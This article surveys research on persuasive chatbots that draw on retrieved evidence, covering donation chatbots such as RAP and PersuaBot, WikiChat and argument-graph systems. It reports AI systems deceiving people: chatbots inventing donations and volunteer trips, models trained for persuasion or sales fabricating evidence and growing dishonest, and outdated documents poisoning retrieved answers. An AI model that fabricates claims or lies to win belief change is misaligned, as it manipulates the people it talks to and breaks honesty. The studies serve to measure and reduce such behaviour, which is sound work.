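# Persuasive dialogue systems that draw on retrieved evidence

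## What does it mean to ground a persuasive dialogue system in retrieved evidence?

A persuasive dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person to change what that person believes or does. In *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) describe one chatbot that asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, recommended travel to Japan, and urged people to take more care over flu and COVID-19. Most such systems now run on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word and can therefore write fluent replies on almost any subject. Those replies can be false, because the model produces a plausible sentence about a charity's finances by the same process whether or not the charity's accounts were in its training text. Researchers use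 the word hallucination for a claim that the model makes up, with no support in its sources or in fact.

A grounded dialogue system searches a fixed collection of texts, called its corpus, or the web before it replies. It selects the passages relevant to the conversation and uses them as input when writing its reply. A claim, meaning a single statement of fact that someone can check on its own, is grounded if the retrieved text supports it, even if that text is wrong.

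### Persuasion as a kind of conversation

*Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a persuader, who intends to change the attitude or behaviour of the other party, the persuadee. The persuader succeeds only if the persuadee changes in this way, whereas in a negotiation both sides look for terms they can accept.

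Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a dataset called PersuasionForGood. To build it, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned one in each pair to persuade the other to donate real money from the task payment to Save the Children. Persuaders received strategy tips and sample sentences, while persuadees knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. The team collected 1,017 typed conversations between people, each about ten turns long, and 545 persuadees (54%) donated.

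Four research assistants then labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence, because a single turn often contained sentences with different purposes. Each label is a dialogue act, a name for what an utterance does in a conversation, such as greeting, asking or proposing a donation. Ten of the labels are persuasive strategies, which describe the role a passage plays in persuading. The table below lists four of the ten, with sentences from the dataset and, in the last column, the kind of text that could support each sentence.

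| Strategy | Its job | Example | What could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Earn trust by citing credentials or results | "And the charity is highly rated with many positive rewards." | A charity evaluator's page |
| Emotion appeal | Stir empathy, anger or guilt | "Millions of children in Syria grow up facing the daily threat of violence." | A report on the war |
| Personal story | Offer an example of giving, or of a child who benefited | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." | The speaker's own life |
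| Source-related inquiry | Find out whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | Nothing; it is a question |

The sentence about Syria is both an emotional appeal and a checkable claim, so a system needs to fact-check emotional appeals too. A sentence can also be labelled a logical appeal without stating a fact. One of the dataset's examples is "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today." Still, much of the persuasion relies on facts. Of the 4,313 sentences that the team labelled, 779 are credibility appeals, the most common strategy, and another 362 give practical information about how the donation works.

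Practical information about how to donate was the only strategy with a significant positive link to giving in an analysis of 252 persuadees. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who already meant to give were probably the ones who asked how. Agreement during the conversation was also an unreliable sign of giving, since 88 of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate gave nothing.

### How retrieval feeds a reply

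Human persuaders can look up their own facts, but a program needs a search component to do so. In one published sample dialogue, a human persuader pastes in a charity's web address and then gives a casualty figure for the first two months of 2018.

The landmark dataset for conversation based on retrieved text, *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), predates today's large models. It contains 22,311 conversations between a curious "apprentice" and a "wizard" who could see Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had retrieved for the last few turns. Before each reply, the wizard chose one sentence to build on or clicked "no sentence used". The wizard's task was to inform and be good company, not to persuade the apprentice to give money, and there was no penalty for replying without a source.

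The search program behind that dataset compared weighted counts of words and short phrases. Later systems mostly compare something close to meaning. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One encoder, a small language model, turned each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and a second encoder turned the user's query into a vector of the same length. Training had adjusted the encoders to produce similar vectors for a question and a passage containing its answer.

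To compare two vectors, the system multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. If the vectors had only two numbers each, a query of (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 against a passage at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 against one at (0.1, 0.9), so the first passage would rank higher. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Unlike counting words, this method can match a question about "overheads" to a passage about "administrative costs". Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) found in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* that learned vectors beat a strong word-matching system by 9 to 19 percentage points in how often a useful passage appeared among the top twenty.

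The last step is almost crude. The system joins the text of the best passages, five or ten of them in the original work, to the text of the query, and the language model writes its output from the combination. In symbols, with x for the input, z for a passage and y for the output, Lewis and colleagues write

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor on the right is the weight of a passage, which grows with the passage's score against the query. The second is the probability that the model produces y given that passage. Many later chatbots drop the sum and put all the chosen evidence into one prompt.

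A persuader needs one more ingredient, because a reply must do a job as well as be relevant. Chen and colleagues trained a model to write its next turn from the conversation so far plus a planned dialogue act, for instance "emotional appeal". Adding retrieved evidence to their formula gives the task in full:

$$p(y \mid h, s, E) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, s, E)$$

Here h is the conversation so far, s is the strategy for this turn, E is the set of retrieved passages, and y is the reply, which the model writes one word-piece y_i at a time. Each word-piece depends on the evidence, the strategy, the conversation and what the model learned in training, so the formula allows the reply to include claims that are not in E.

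The persuasive strategy can also shape the search. A question-answering system takes its query from the user's words. *ARGUS* (2026), a system for writing persuasive arguments, instead writes a separate web query for each subtopic, based on what that part of the argument has to achieve. This makes the retrieved passages more likely to be usable, but also likely to lean one way, since a search for inspiring results will favor them over discouraging ones.

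### Grounded, accurate and honest

People often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and a persuasive system can satisfy any one of them without the others.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a fairly exact test for "grounded". A statement s is grounded in a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The statement must be complete enough to judge. In the paper's example, "He was 25 years old" can be tested only once the conversation makes clear that it means George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Each statement also needs a time, since "died over 15 years ago" can be false one year and true the next. The test deliberately does not check whether P is true. Furumai and colleagues used Save the Children's own website as the corpus in their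 donation experiments, so "grounded" there means "according to Save the Children".

A claim is accurate if it is true, whether or not the system found support for it. A grounded claim can be inaccurate, most simply because the retrieved page is old. Furumai and colleagues print a conversation in which their chatbot reports that 85% of a charity's spending went to program services in fiscal year 2021. In another of their conversations, the same figure appears without a year. If the share has changed since, the undated claim is false, even though the old page still appears to support it.

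Retrieving an outdated document can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gathered 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance or rules had changed. They took only questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then gave it a genuine but outdated document. Even without an instruction to trust the document, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. With an instruction to follow it, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, went from right to wrong on 74 of 83 medical questions. Changing the stated date of the question made little difference, but when the prompt spelled out when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases. Search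 engines don't reliably filter out outdated pages either. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information, outdated documents turned up at hit rates above 50%. For a chatbot that promotes vaccination using a collection of health pages, keeping those pages current is as important as the choice of model.

The opposite case, an accurate but ungrounded answer, is just as ordinary. On one set of questions, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. A strict grounding check would reject those answers because the model drew them from its training.

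A statement's honesty depends on what the speaker believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it as true. As a stand-in for a model's belief, they use the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. Across 27 models, more training computation went with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honesty under pressure (−0.60). *Truthful AI* (2021) argues that a rule of honesty would not be enough by itself, because an honest system can still be wrong repeatedly. If a model has learned the current advice but repeats old advice from an outdated document, it might be lying, or the document might have changed its belief. Ren and colleagues exclude prompts with supposed new evidence from their benchmark for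 this reason.

Some of a chatbot's false claims are about itself, and better retrieval would not fix these. Furumai and colleagues give the example "I donate $1 to Save the Children every month". A chatbot makes no donations, so no retrieved page, even one about the charity's monthly donors, could make this sentence true. One participant in their study complained that an earlier design "said that it donated regularly". Their "honest" rating covers only false claims to a human body or a human past, so a chatbot could get the top score while inventing statistics.

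Human dialogue data contains lines that a machine could not truthfully say. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) showed raters about 100 persuader turns from PersuasionForGood and asked whether a machine could say them truthfully. The raters judged that it could not for about 10% of those turns, and for about 14% of turns from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, where the speaker could consult an encyclopedia. The samples are small, with around four raters per turn, but they make it doubtful that access to facts removes the problem.

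### Why a goal strains grounding

A system that only answers questions can reasonably admit that it doesn't know when its search finds nothing. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a chatbot built on Wikipedia, responds in that case with "Sorry, I'm not sure", adapted to the conversation. With this fallback, 97.9% of its claims were accurate when checked against Wikipedia in conversations with people about recent topics. A persuasive system that gives the same response when someone asks whether donations go astray will probably lose the donation.

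Furumai and colleagues applied WikiChat's method to donation requests, using the charity's website as the corpus, and checkers found support for 88.8% of the system's claims in conversations with people. This figure is not directly comparable with WikiChat's higher one, because WikiChat was running on GPT-4 rather than the weaker GPT-3.5, and a charity's website covers far less than Wikipedia does. The transcripts suggest that after the checking step removed unsupported claims, the model still had to produce something persuasive from what was left, and invented new claims to fill the gaps. A language model used on its own for the same task made up a girl named Maria whom the charity had rescued from poverty.

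Training a model to persuade makes it fabricate more, at least when the training rewards only belief change. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. One model played the prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each turn. After 100 training steps, the smaller of their two main prosecutors moved a stubborn juror by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the evidence list had not changed. Prosecutors fabricated more with stubborn jurors than with neutral ones, which fits the idea that models invent most where honest material falls short.

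Not all of those fabrications were lies. Wei and colleagues asked the model that had made the claims whether each was true of the case. The model labelled some false, which points to deception, and others true, which points to hallucination. It labelled more of them true when the question came in the middle of the prosecutor's speech than when it came separately, and later stages of training made it worse at spotting the same fabrications. A system can apparently become more persuasive while becoming less able to tell what its evidence supports.

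Experiments with sales and bargaining have also found a trade-off between honesty and success. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small model for profit in negotiations, and it got better deals but became more dishonest. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), adjusting the internal signals of a model acting as a salesperson towards honesty lowered its sales score. However, the buyers and jurors in these studies were language models, and people may be quicker or slower to notice an invented fact.

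A dialogue system can sometimes persuade while staying truthful. In the Old Bailey trials, plain logical appeals, like fabrication, were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. *AI-LieDar* (2024) found that truthfulness lowered GPT-4o's success in some scenarios, but it also describes a run in which the model was truthful and succeeded. The model had to persuade a noise-sensitive tenant to renew a lease during building work. It disclosed the work and offered a discount and flexible terms, and the tenant renewed.

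## How did early systems combine facts, social replies and persuasive appeals?

Before one large language model could handle a whole conversation, builders of persuasive chatbots divided the work among several smaller programs. Chen and colleagues did this in the Response-Agenda Pushing Framework (RAP), which they trained on the donation conversations in PersuasionForGood. A typical RAP turn first responds to what the persuadee has just written, then delivers the next appeal on a fixed list.

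### One turn through RAP

In one published conversation, a persuadee remarked that many developing countries have no systems to protect children from preventable deaths. RAP used a program called the dispatcher to classify this remark by its dialogue act. The dispatcher sends factual questions to a factual module and comments to a social module. If the persuadee has only acknowledged the last message, with a reply such as "I see", RAP skips both modules and makes its next appeal.

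The remark was a comment, so it went to the social module, a copy of BlenderBot 2.0, which is a small-talk chatbot that can search the web and has about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its reply agreed with the persuadee and added that children in poor countries lack support, "especially in war zones". RAP discards any reply that BlenderBot labels as potentially unsafe.

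If the persuadee had asked who founded the charity, the factual module would have responded instead. It stores questions from the training conversations together with the answers that people gave. An encoder called Sentence-BERT turns the new question into a vector u and each stored question into a vector v. The module then returns the answer whose question has the smallest cosine distance from the new one:

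$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the multiply-and-add score described earlier. Dividing it by the lengths of the two vectors makes the result depend only on their directions. The vector (0.9, 0.1) is about 0.01 away from (0.8, 0.2) and 0.78 away from (0.1, 0.9). This calculation compares one question with another, and no step compares the stored answer with a source. Chen and colleagues don't mention a maximum distance, so a question unlike any in the store would presumably still get an answer.

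A third model, BART, wrote the second half of the turn. The team fine-tuned (further trained) this 406-million-parameter language model on four-fifths of the 300 labelled PersuasionForGood conversations and kept the rest for validation and testing. Its input was the conversation so far, including the social module's reply, plus the previous act and the next one on the agenda. The agenda has eleven acts: a greeting, a question about the charity, a personal question, appeals to credibility, emotion and logic, a statement that the persuader will donate, a reminder that small sums help, a personal story, the request for a donation, and a goodbye. This order follows the most common act at each point in the human conversations.

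An emotional appeal was due, so BART generated a sentence saying it was hard to imagine a child growing up under "the daily threat of violence". Chen and colleagues present this as building on the mention of war zones. It may be less responsive than it looks, because the phrase comes almost word for word from the human dataset, and BART also produced it when running alone in a conversation where the persuadee had said nothing about war.

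### Training BART to make the planned appeal

Ordinary fine-tuning did not make BART follow the agenda. Chen and colleagues report that it never produced the planned act more than 30% of the time, so they added a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$L_p = L_c + \alpha\,[f(y) \neq c]$$

L_c is the usual loss for a language model that receives an instruction. It adds up −log p for every word in the human persuader's sentence, where p is the probability the model gave that word after reading the earlier words and the planned act c. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. In the second term, y is the sentence that BART generates and f is a classifier that labels it with a dialogue act. The square bracket equals 1 if that label differs from the planned act and 0 if it matches, and α sets the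 size of the penalty.

With this loss, BART's accuracy on held-out conversations rose to 62.4%, but it is hard to say why. Training calculates how a very small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The bracket has no slope, or gradient, for training to follow, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the generated sentence the same, and the bracket stays at 0 or 1. In the rare case where the sentence does change, the bracket can only jump between 0 and 1. As written, L_p therefore pushes the weights in exactly the same direction as L_c alone.

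Known ways around this problem include treating the penalty as a negative reward in reinforcement learning, replacing the bracket with a smooth score, and training several versions with the ordinary loss, then keeping the one with the fewest penalties. Chen and colleagues say they tuned α along with settings such as the learning rate, but they don't explain how the penalty affected the weights. Anyone trying to reproduce the increase from 30% to 62.4% would have to guess the method from the paper or work it out from the code.

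The classifier is also unreliable. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.66. Chen and colleagues argue that this limits any model trained against it.

### What 108 students thought of it

To test the whole system, the team recruited 111 students from a university class on natural language processing and dropped three who could not name the charity afterwards. Of the rest, 51 had been randomly assigned by a link to BART alone, which worked through the agenda, and 57 to RAP. The students knew they were talking to a machine, and they rated it from 1 to 5 after seven to ten turns.

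Ratings of competence rose from 2.53 with BART alone to 3.00 with RAP, and ratings of confidence rose from 3.35 to 3.72. Both differences were statistically significant. Students also wrote longer replies to RAP, at 5.75 words a turn compared with 3.70 for BART alone. Persuasiveness and intention to donate, the ratings closest to the system's purpose, rose only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.72 and from 3.00 to 3.19, and neither difference was significant.

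The groups were too small to show that facts and small talk fail to persuade. The published averages and spreads are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.3 in persuasiveness to a rise of about 0.5. Stated intention to donate is also a poor measure of giving, since some PersuasionForGood workers agreed to donate and then gave nothing.

The sample was too small to test each module separately, so Chen and colleagues looked at the conversations that triggered each one. In the 33 conversations that triggered the factual module, intention to donate averaged 3.33 and friendliness 3.58, compared with 3.00 and 3.16 for BART alone. The researchers suggest that answering people's questions makes them feel heard.

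That may be true, but the factual module runs only when someone asks a question, and people who ask questions about a charity may already be more interested in it. The comparison is between these students and everyone who used BART alone, whether or not they asked questions. The published averages also imply that the 24 RAP students who never triggered the factual module had an average intention of 3.00, the same as the BART group. Either useful answers or a prior interest in giving could produce that pattern. Nearly all of the 33 conversations also triggered the social module, so it is even harder to attribute the result to the facts. A fair test would randomly switch the factual module on or off for people who had already asked a question.

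### Facts from earlier persuaders

The larger problem with the factual module is that its answers came from workers whom Wang and colleagues had assigned to win a donation, and RAP has no step that checks what they wrote. Its answers are therefore grounded only in the claims of people who were asking for money for the charity. Chen and colleagues say the module is meant to keep answers consistent, which is a fair description of what it can do. But if a worker got the charity's founding date wrong, RAP could repeat the wrong date to every persuadee who asked.

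Stored answers can be a sound design if someone writes them carefully. IBM and Johns Hopkins built a vaccine chatbot, Vira, with more than 300 prepared responses. According to Fierce Biotech's *No microchips here*, these responses convey evidence-based information in a chatty style. When asked whether a vaccine can alter a person's DNA, Vira replies that none of the COVID-19 vaccines will, and adds "Pinky swear!" Vira differs from RAP mostly in who wrote the answers and why.

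Even if BART gave better answers, the agenda would still require it to make false claims about itself. One act calls for the persuader to announce a donation, with the example "I think I'll donate a bit of my money to Save the Children, $2." Another calls for a personal story. When BART ran alone, it told one student that it had a great story about helping a child "in the first two months of the new year". The wording resembles a sentence in the human dataset about children killed or injured in the first two months of 2018, so BART may have drawn on a casualty report when it claimed to have helped a child.

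Such claims can influence people even when they know they are talking to a machine. In the conversation about preventable deaths, RAP later said it was going to donate. The student replied, "You encourage me to get into the habit of donating as well."

The social module probably added more claims of this kind. Gros and colleagues found that raters judged about a third of the original BlenderBot's replies to be things a machine could not truthfully say. The share was similar for BlenderBot 2, although many of the prompts in that sample asked whether the speaker was a robot.

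RAP also responded poorly to events outside its data. When a student brought up the war in Ukraine, which never appears in the training conversations, BlenderBot produced nothing that passed its safety filter, so BART replied alone. After the student said they were worried about the children there, BART answered that it also worried about children in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Libya, and announced a donation. A little later it promised to give to "a charity that helps Ukrainian children". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such replies can seem dismissive. The promise was false, although it responded to the student's concern about Ukraine more directly than the system's earlier replies.

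Chen and colleagues describe RAP as easy to adapt to other subjects if there are enough labelled conversations to train a classifier. Furumai and colleagues later compared RAP with their own chatbot, but only on the donation task, because RAP's strategies and stored responses were specific to Save the Children.

### A larger model on the same agenda

A year later the team replaced most of these parts with a prompt. *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the new version, which replaced BART with InstructGPT, a much larger language model from OpenAI, without any fine-tuning. The prompt contained a short paragraph about the charity, the conversation so far, and a sentence stating the next act, such as "The Persuader uses a logical appeal." An instruction to acknowledge the persuadee's response replaced BlenderBot. The system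 kept the agenda and the store of past answers. When the factual module found an answer, the system placed it at the end of the prompt as the opening of the persuader's next line, and InstructGPT continued from there.

The team compared the two versions with 100 crowdworkers, of whom 52 used RAP and 48 used the prompted version. The table shows the crowdworkers' ratings beside the students'. An asterisk marks a rating that differs significantly, at the 5% level, from the other system's rating in the same study.

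| Rating, 1 to 5 | BART alone (students) | RAP (students) | RAP (crowdworkers) | Prompted version (crowdworkers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 2.53 | 3.00* | 3.81 | 4.21* |
| Confident | 3.35 | 3.72* | 3.94 | 4.35* |
| Convincing | 3.02 | 3.11 | 3.77 | 4.29* |
| Persuasive | 2.63 | 2.72 | 3.83 | 4.06 |
| Increased intention to donate | 3.00 | 3.19 | 4.00 | 4.15 |
| Dishonest | 2.14 | 1.91 | 2.90 | 2.70 |

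The prompted version seemed more convincing, but again the ratings for persuasiveness and intention did not rise significantly. RAP scored 2.72 for persuasiveness with students of language technology and 3.83 with crowdworkers, and this difference between audiences was far larger than the improvement from changing the software in either study.

The 2023 experiments also suggest that the earlier figure of 62.4% understated BART's performance. Crowdworkers who judged a sample of replies found that BART had performed the planned act 88% of the time and InstructGPT 89%. The human persuaders' sentences matched their official labels only 83% of the time.

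The more fluent model still told false personal stories. The instruction for one dialogue act reads "The Persuader talks about how often they donate to charities", so the model has to invent a habit. In one conversation, a crowdworker asked whether the charity worked in Brazil. The system said it did and added, "Last year, I had the opportunity to travel there and volunteer with them." The crowdworker was delighted because they lived in Brazil, and later agreed that the chatbot was persuasive and had increased their intention to donate. Chen and colleagues describe the system's replies in this exchange as coherent anecdotes and don't mention that the trip never happened.

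The prompted version did better on Ukraine. When a crowdworker asked whether Save the Children was involved there, it correctly replied that the charity had been present since 2014. This claim probably came from InstructGPT's training data, which ended in 2021, rather than from the retrieved answers. The reply also didn't address the war that began in 2022, which the crowdworker was most likely asking about.

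### Retrieving arguments

A system can often answer a question about a charity with a fact, but it needs a counterargument to answer someone who objects to university fees. Several research groups built systems that retrieve counterarguments. For *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, Chalaguine and Hunter (2020) collected 1,288 short arguments about UK university fees from crowdworkers and arranged them in a graph, where an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. For example, the argument that the government should fund universities is attacked by the argument that this would raise taxes for people who never attend one.

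Their chatbot defends fees. It compares what the user types with the arguments in the graph, again by cosine similarity, and replies with one of the counterarguments to the closest match. A baseline version picks the counterargument at random. A "strategic" version first uses a classifier to identify the user's concern, such as student debt, jobs or fairness, and then picks a counterargument that addresses the same concern. If either version finds nothing suitable, it uses one of seven general arguments for fees.

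Fifty people talked to each version. With the baseline, four moved towards supporting fees and five moved away. With the strategic version, 23 moved towards supporting fees and one moved away. This effect is far larger than any in the RAP studies, and it suggests that relevance to a person's own worry matters a great deal. But at least some of the baseline chats came first, because the classifier's training data included arguments that users had typed to the baseline chatbot, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Also, in an average chat, only five of the chatbot's twelve arguments came from the graph, and the other seven came from the general list.

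An argument graph records which arguments attack which others, but not whether any of them is true. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) describes a system with two graphs, one for abolishing the £9,000 fee and one for keeping it. The system argues for whichever side the user rejects. The graphs contain 106 and 119 arguments drawn from the same pool of 146, so at least 79 arguments appear in both. An argument that defends the goal in one graph typically attacks it in the other.

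In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, Farag, Brand and colleagues (2023) wanted to make people more tolerant of opposing views without necessarily changing their minds. They began with 183 conversations about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination, in which a human "wizard" secretly played the chatbot. Software suggested arguments from Kialo, a public debate website. For vaccination, the team added several hundred arguments from earlier studies, most of them written by participants in research on anti-vaccination attitudes. The wizards did not rely much on the search program's ranking. Only 21% of the arguments they used came from the top ten suggestions, and they edited about three quarters of the arguments they chose.

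The team then built two chatbots. One retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the other retrieved the debate arguments and had further training on the wizards' conversations. Before and after each chat, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that people on the other side had good reasons for their position. Agreement rose by 0.35 with the human wizards, about 0.22 with either chatbot, and 0.08 with a control chatbot that talked about holidays. Only the wizards' result differed significantly from the control.

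Participants nevertheless rated the argument chatbot as more persuasive than the Wikipedia one (4.33 against 3.71) and more knowledgeable (5.32 against 4.45). Its extra training could explain some of this. Participants rated it as more knowledgeable even though it retrieved opinions from a debate site and the team had told them that nobody had fact-checked the chatbot's statements. The Wikipedia chatbot was not always accurate either. In a chat about COVID-19 vaccines, it changed the subject to other diseases and described shingles as the common cold.

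In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested newer models to compare how persuasive arguments seem with how well they hold up. They staged 192 debates about government intervention in the UK among 13 students and nine versions of three language models. Under the formal rules, a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 crowdworkers compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine model versions ranked above every student with the crowdworkers, but a student came first under the formal rules.

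Some versions could retrieve supporting and attacking arguments from a graph. These ranked higher with the crowd than otherwise similar versions without retrieval. GPT-4o rose from fifth to first, Grok 3 from fourth to second, and Mistral Medium from seventh to sixth. In the formal ranking, GPT-4o fell from 11th to 13th and Grok 3 from third to 14th, while Mistral Medium rose from eighth to fifth. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests. Each model also judged whether it had itself conceded, so a low formal rank may partly reflect a tendency to concede.

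## How can a language model swap invented claims for retrieved facts and keep its strategy?

RAP began with an agenda and had a language model carry it out. PersuaBot, a chatbot that Furumai and colleagues built two years later, first has a large language model write a complete reply with no agenda or sources. It then calls the model again to identify how each part of the draft helps persuade, and to replace the parts that the corpus does not support.

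PersuaBot needs no labelled conversations to train on, because its strategies come from the model's own drafts. Furumai and colleagues moved it from charity to travel and health by changing the task instruction and the corpus. They kept the same worked examples in its prompts, although all were about donations.

### From Maria to Maha and Maya

In the paper's main example, a persuadee says they may not understand complex international situations and asks what Save the Children does. In its draft reply, the model describes Maria, a girl it invented, who drops out of school to help her family and goes back with the charity's support.

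PersuaBot first has the model split the draft into sections and label each one with its strategy. The labels are free text, such as "acknowledge user feelings" or "tell an impact story of an individual". In simulated donation conversations, the model produced 1,714 labels. Furumai and colleagues sorted them into 72 kinds with help from GPT-4, compared with the ten kinds in PersuasionForGood.

PersuaBot next breaks each section into claims. For every claim, it retrieves passages with ColBERT, a search program that represents each word as a vector and compares the words of a query with those of a passage one by one. The model then reasons in writing about whether the passages support the claim. Sections without factual claims skip this check. The table shows the result for each of the draft's three sections.

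| Section of the draft | Strategy label | Result of the check | Section of the final reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity works in over 100 countries | Share the organization's reach and impact | Supported | The charity has saved over a billion children |
| Maria leaves school and goes back | Tell an impact story | Not supported | A landmine injures two sisters, and the charity helps them |
| A donation can help more children like Maria | Emphasize the impact of donation | Not checked | A donation can save more children like the two sisters |

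For the failed section, a further prompt gives the model the text about Maria, the strategy label, the charity's name and the latest turns of the conversation. It instructs the model to identify the information the section was meant to provide and phrase it as a Google search. The resulting query is for inspiring stories of children whom Save the Children has saved. The search returns the story of Maha, aged 10, and her sister Maya, 16. A landmine injured them while they were collecting firewood in Yemen, and the charity helped them get treatment.

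A search for "story of a girl named Maria" would probably have missed the sisters' story. Maria is invented, so the charity's website has no page about her, but a search program that ranks passages by similarity still returns the closest ones it has. Those might mention a real Maria in some other role, or describe school programmes without telling any child's story. The sisters' story shares almost nothing with Maria's except its purpose in the conversation, so the query has to describe that purpose.

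Meanwhile, a separate module searches for an answer to the persuadee's question about the charity's activities and finds the figure of a billion children. PersuaBot skips this step if the persuadee has not asked anything.

The last prompt lists the strategies, the facts found for each one, and the facts that answer the persuadee's question. It instructs the model to use every strategy, though not necessarily every fact, and to add no facts of its own. The model then rewrites the whole reply, because if it only pasted in the new story, the closing sentence would still mention helping more children like Maria, who was in the old one.

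Rewriting also gives the model another chance to invent something, and no later step in the published pipeline checks the result. The paper quotes the sentence about a billion children in two versions, one with "more than 100 countries" and one with more than 100 years of activity. Only the version with countries matches the retrieved fact. The authors may have made this error rather than the chatbot, but a free rewrite can easily introduce this kind of change. In conversations with people, checkers found support for 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims.

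When PersuaBot's search for a substitute finds nothing, it drops the strategy and writes a report for its developers. In one test, it was raising money for Doctors Without Borders, and a simulated user (a language model playing the persuadee) said they would rather support military heritage. PersuaBot drafted a reply saying that the organization also treats military personnel, then searched for evidence, found none, and left the point out.

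### Why deletion weakens the appeal

WikiChat, Semnani and colleagues' factual chatbot, also has a model draft a reply and split it into claims. It then retrieves two passages for each claim. If the passages contradict the claim or are inconclusive, WikiChat deletes it without looking for a replacement. About a third of the claims in its drafts failed this check, and the share was higher for obscure or recent topics.

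WikiChat does add facts, but it finds them by searching for what the user wants to know. Depending on the model, this search supplied between 68% and 76% of the claims in its final replies. That works well for someone with questions. In the example about Maria, WikiChat could still have explained what the charity does, but it would have deleted her story, the part of the appeal most likely to move someone, without replacing it with another child's.

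WikiChat has little to search for when the persuadee asks no questions. One participant in the study by Furumai and colleagues complained about having to get the chatbot to say positive things about the charity. In a simulated conversation about travel to Japan, the user asked for video games or manga. WikiChat replied that it wasn't sure, which was honest but did nothing to promote the trip, and then repeated its earlier suggestions of tea ceremonies, temples and kimonos word for word.

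Semnani and colleagues explicitly left persuasion outside the scope of their work, so none of this makes WikiChat a bad design. They also found that careful checking increased the time per turn with GPT-3.5 from 1.1 seconds for the model alone to 14.4 seconds for WikiChat. PersuaBot relies on a similar chain of model calls.

### How persuasive people found it

Furumai and colleagues recruited 160 crowdworkers and assigned 40 to each of four chatbots for a conversation about donating to Save the Children. They also ran conversations with simulated users, some "soft" and some "tough", and had three crowdworkers rate each chatbot from the transcripts. The table shows the average persuasiveness ratings for the donation task, from 1 to 5.

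| Persuadees and base model | PersuaBot | Plain model | WikiChat's method | RAP, prompted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-3.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Soft simulated users, GPT-3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Tough simulated users, GPT-3.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Soft simulated users, Llama 3 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Tough simulated users, Llama 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

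PersuaBot's lead over WikiChat's method is fairly well supported. If the spreads Furumai and colleagues report are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the lead among people runs from about 0.3 to 1.3 points. PersuaBot also scored higher in all twelve simulated comparisons across charity, travel and health, by an average of about 0.4 with GPT-3.5 and 1.0 with Llama 3. However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the replacement step, because PersuaBot's final prompt, unlike WikiChat's, also lists the strategies to use.

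PersuaBot's lead over plain GPT-3.5 is less certain. Among people, the same calculation gives an interval from just below zero to about 0.8. In the twelve simulated comparisons, PersuaBot scored higher five times and lower five times, with two ties. Furumai and colleagues attribute its persuasiveness to the large number of strategies it uses. That could explain why it beat RAP, which follows a fixed agenda, but not a lead over plain GPT-3.5, because PersuaBot takes its strategies from drafts that the same model writes.

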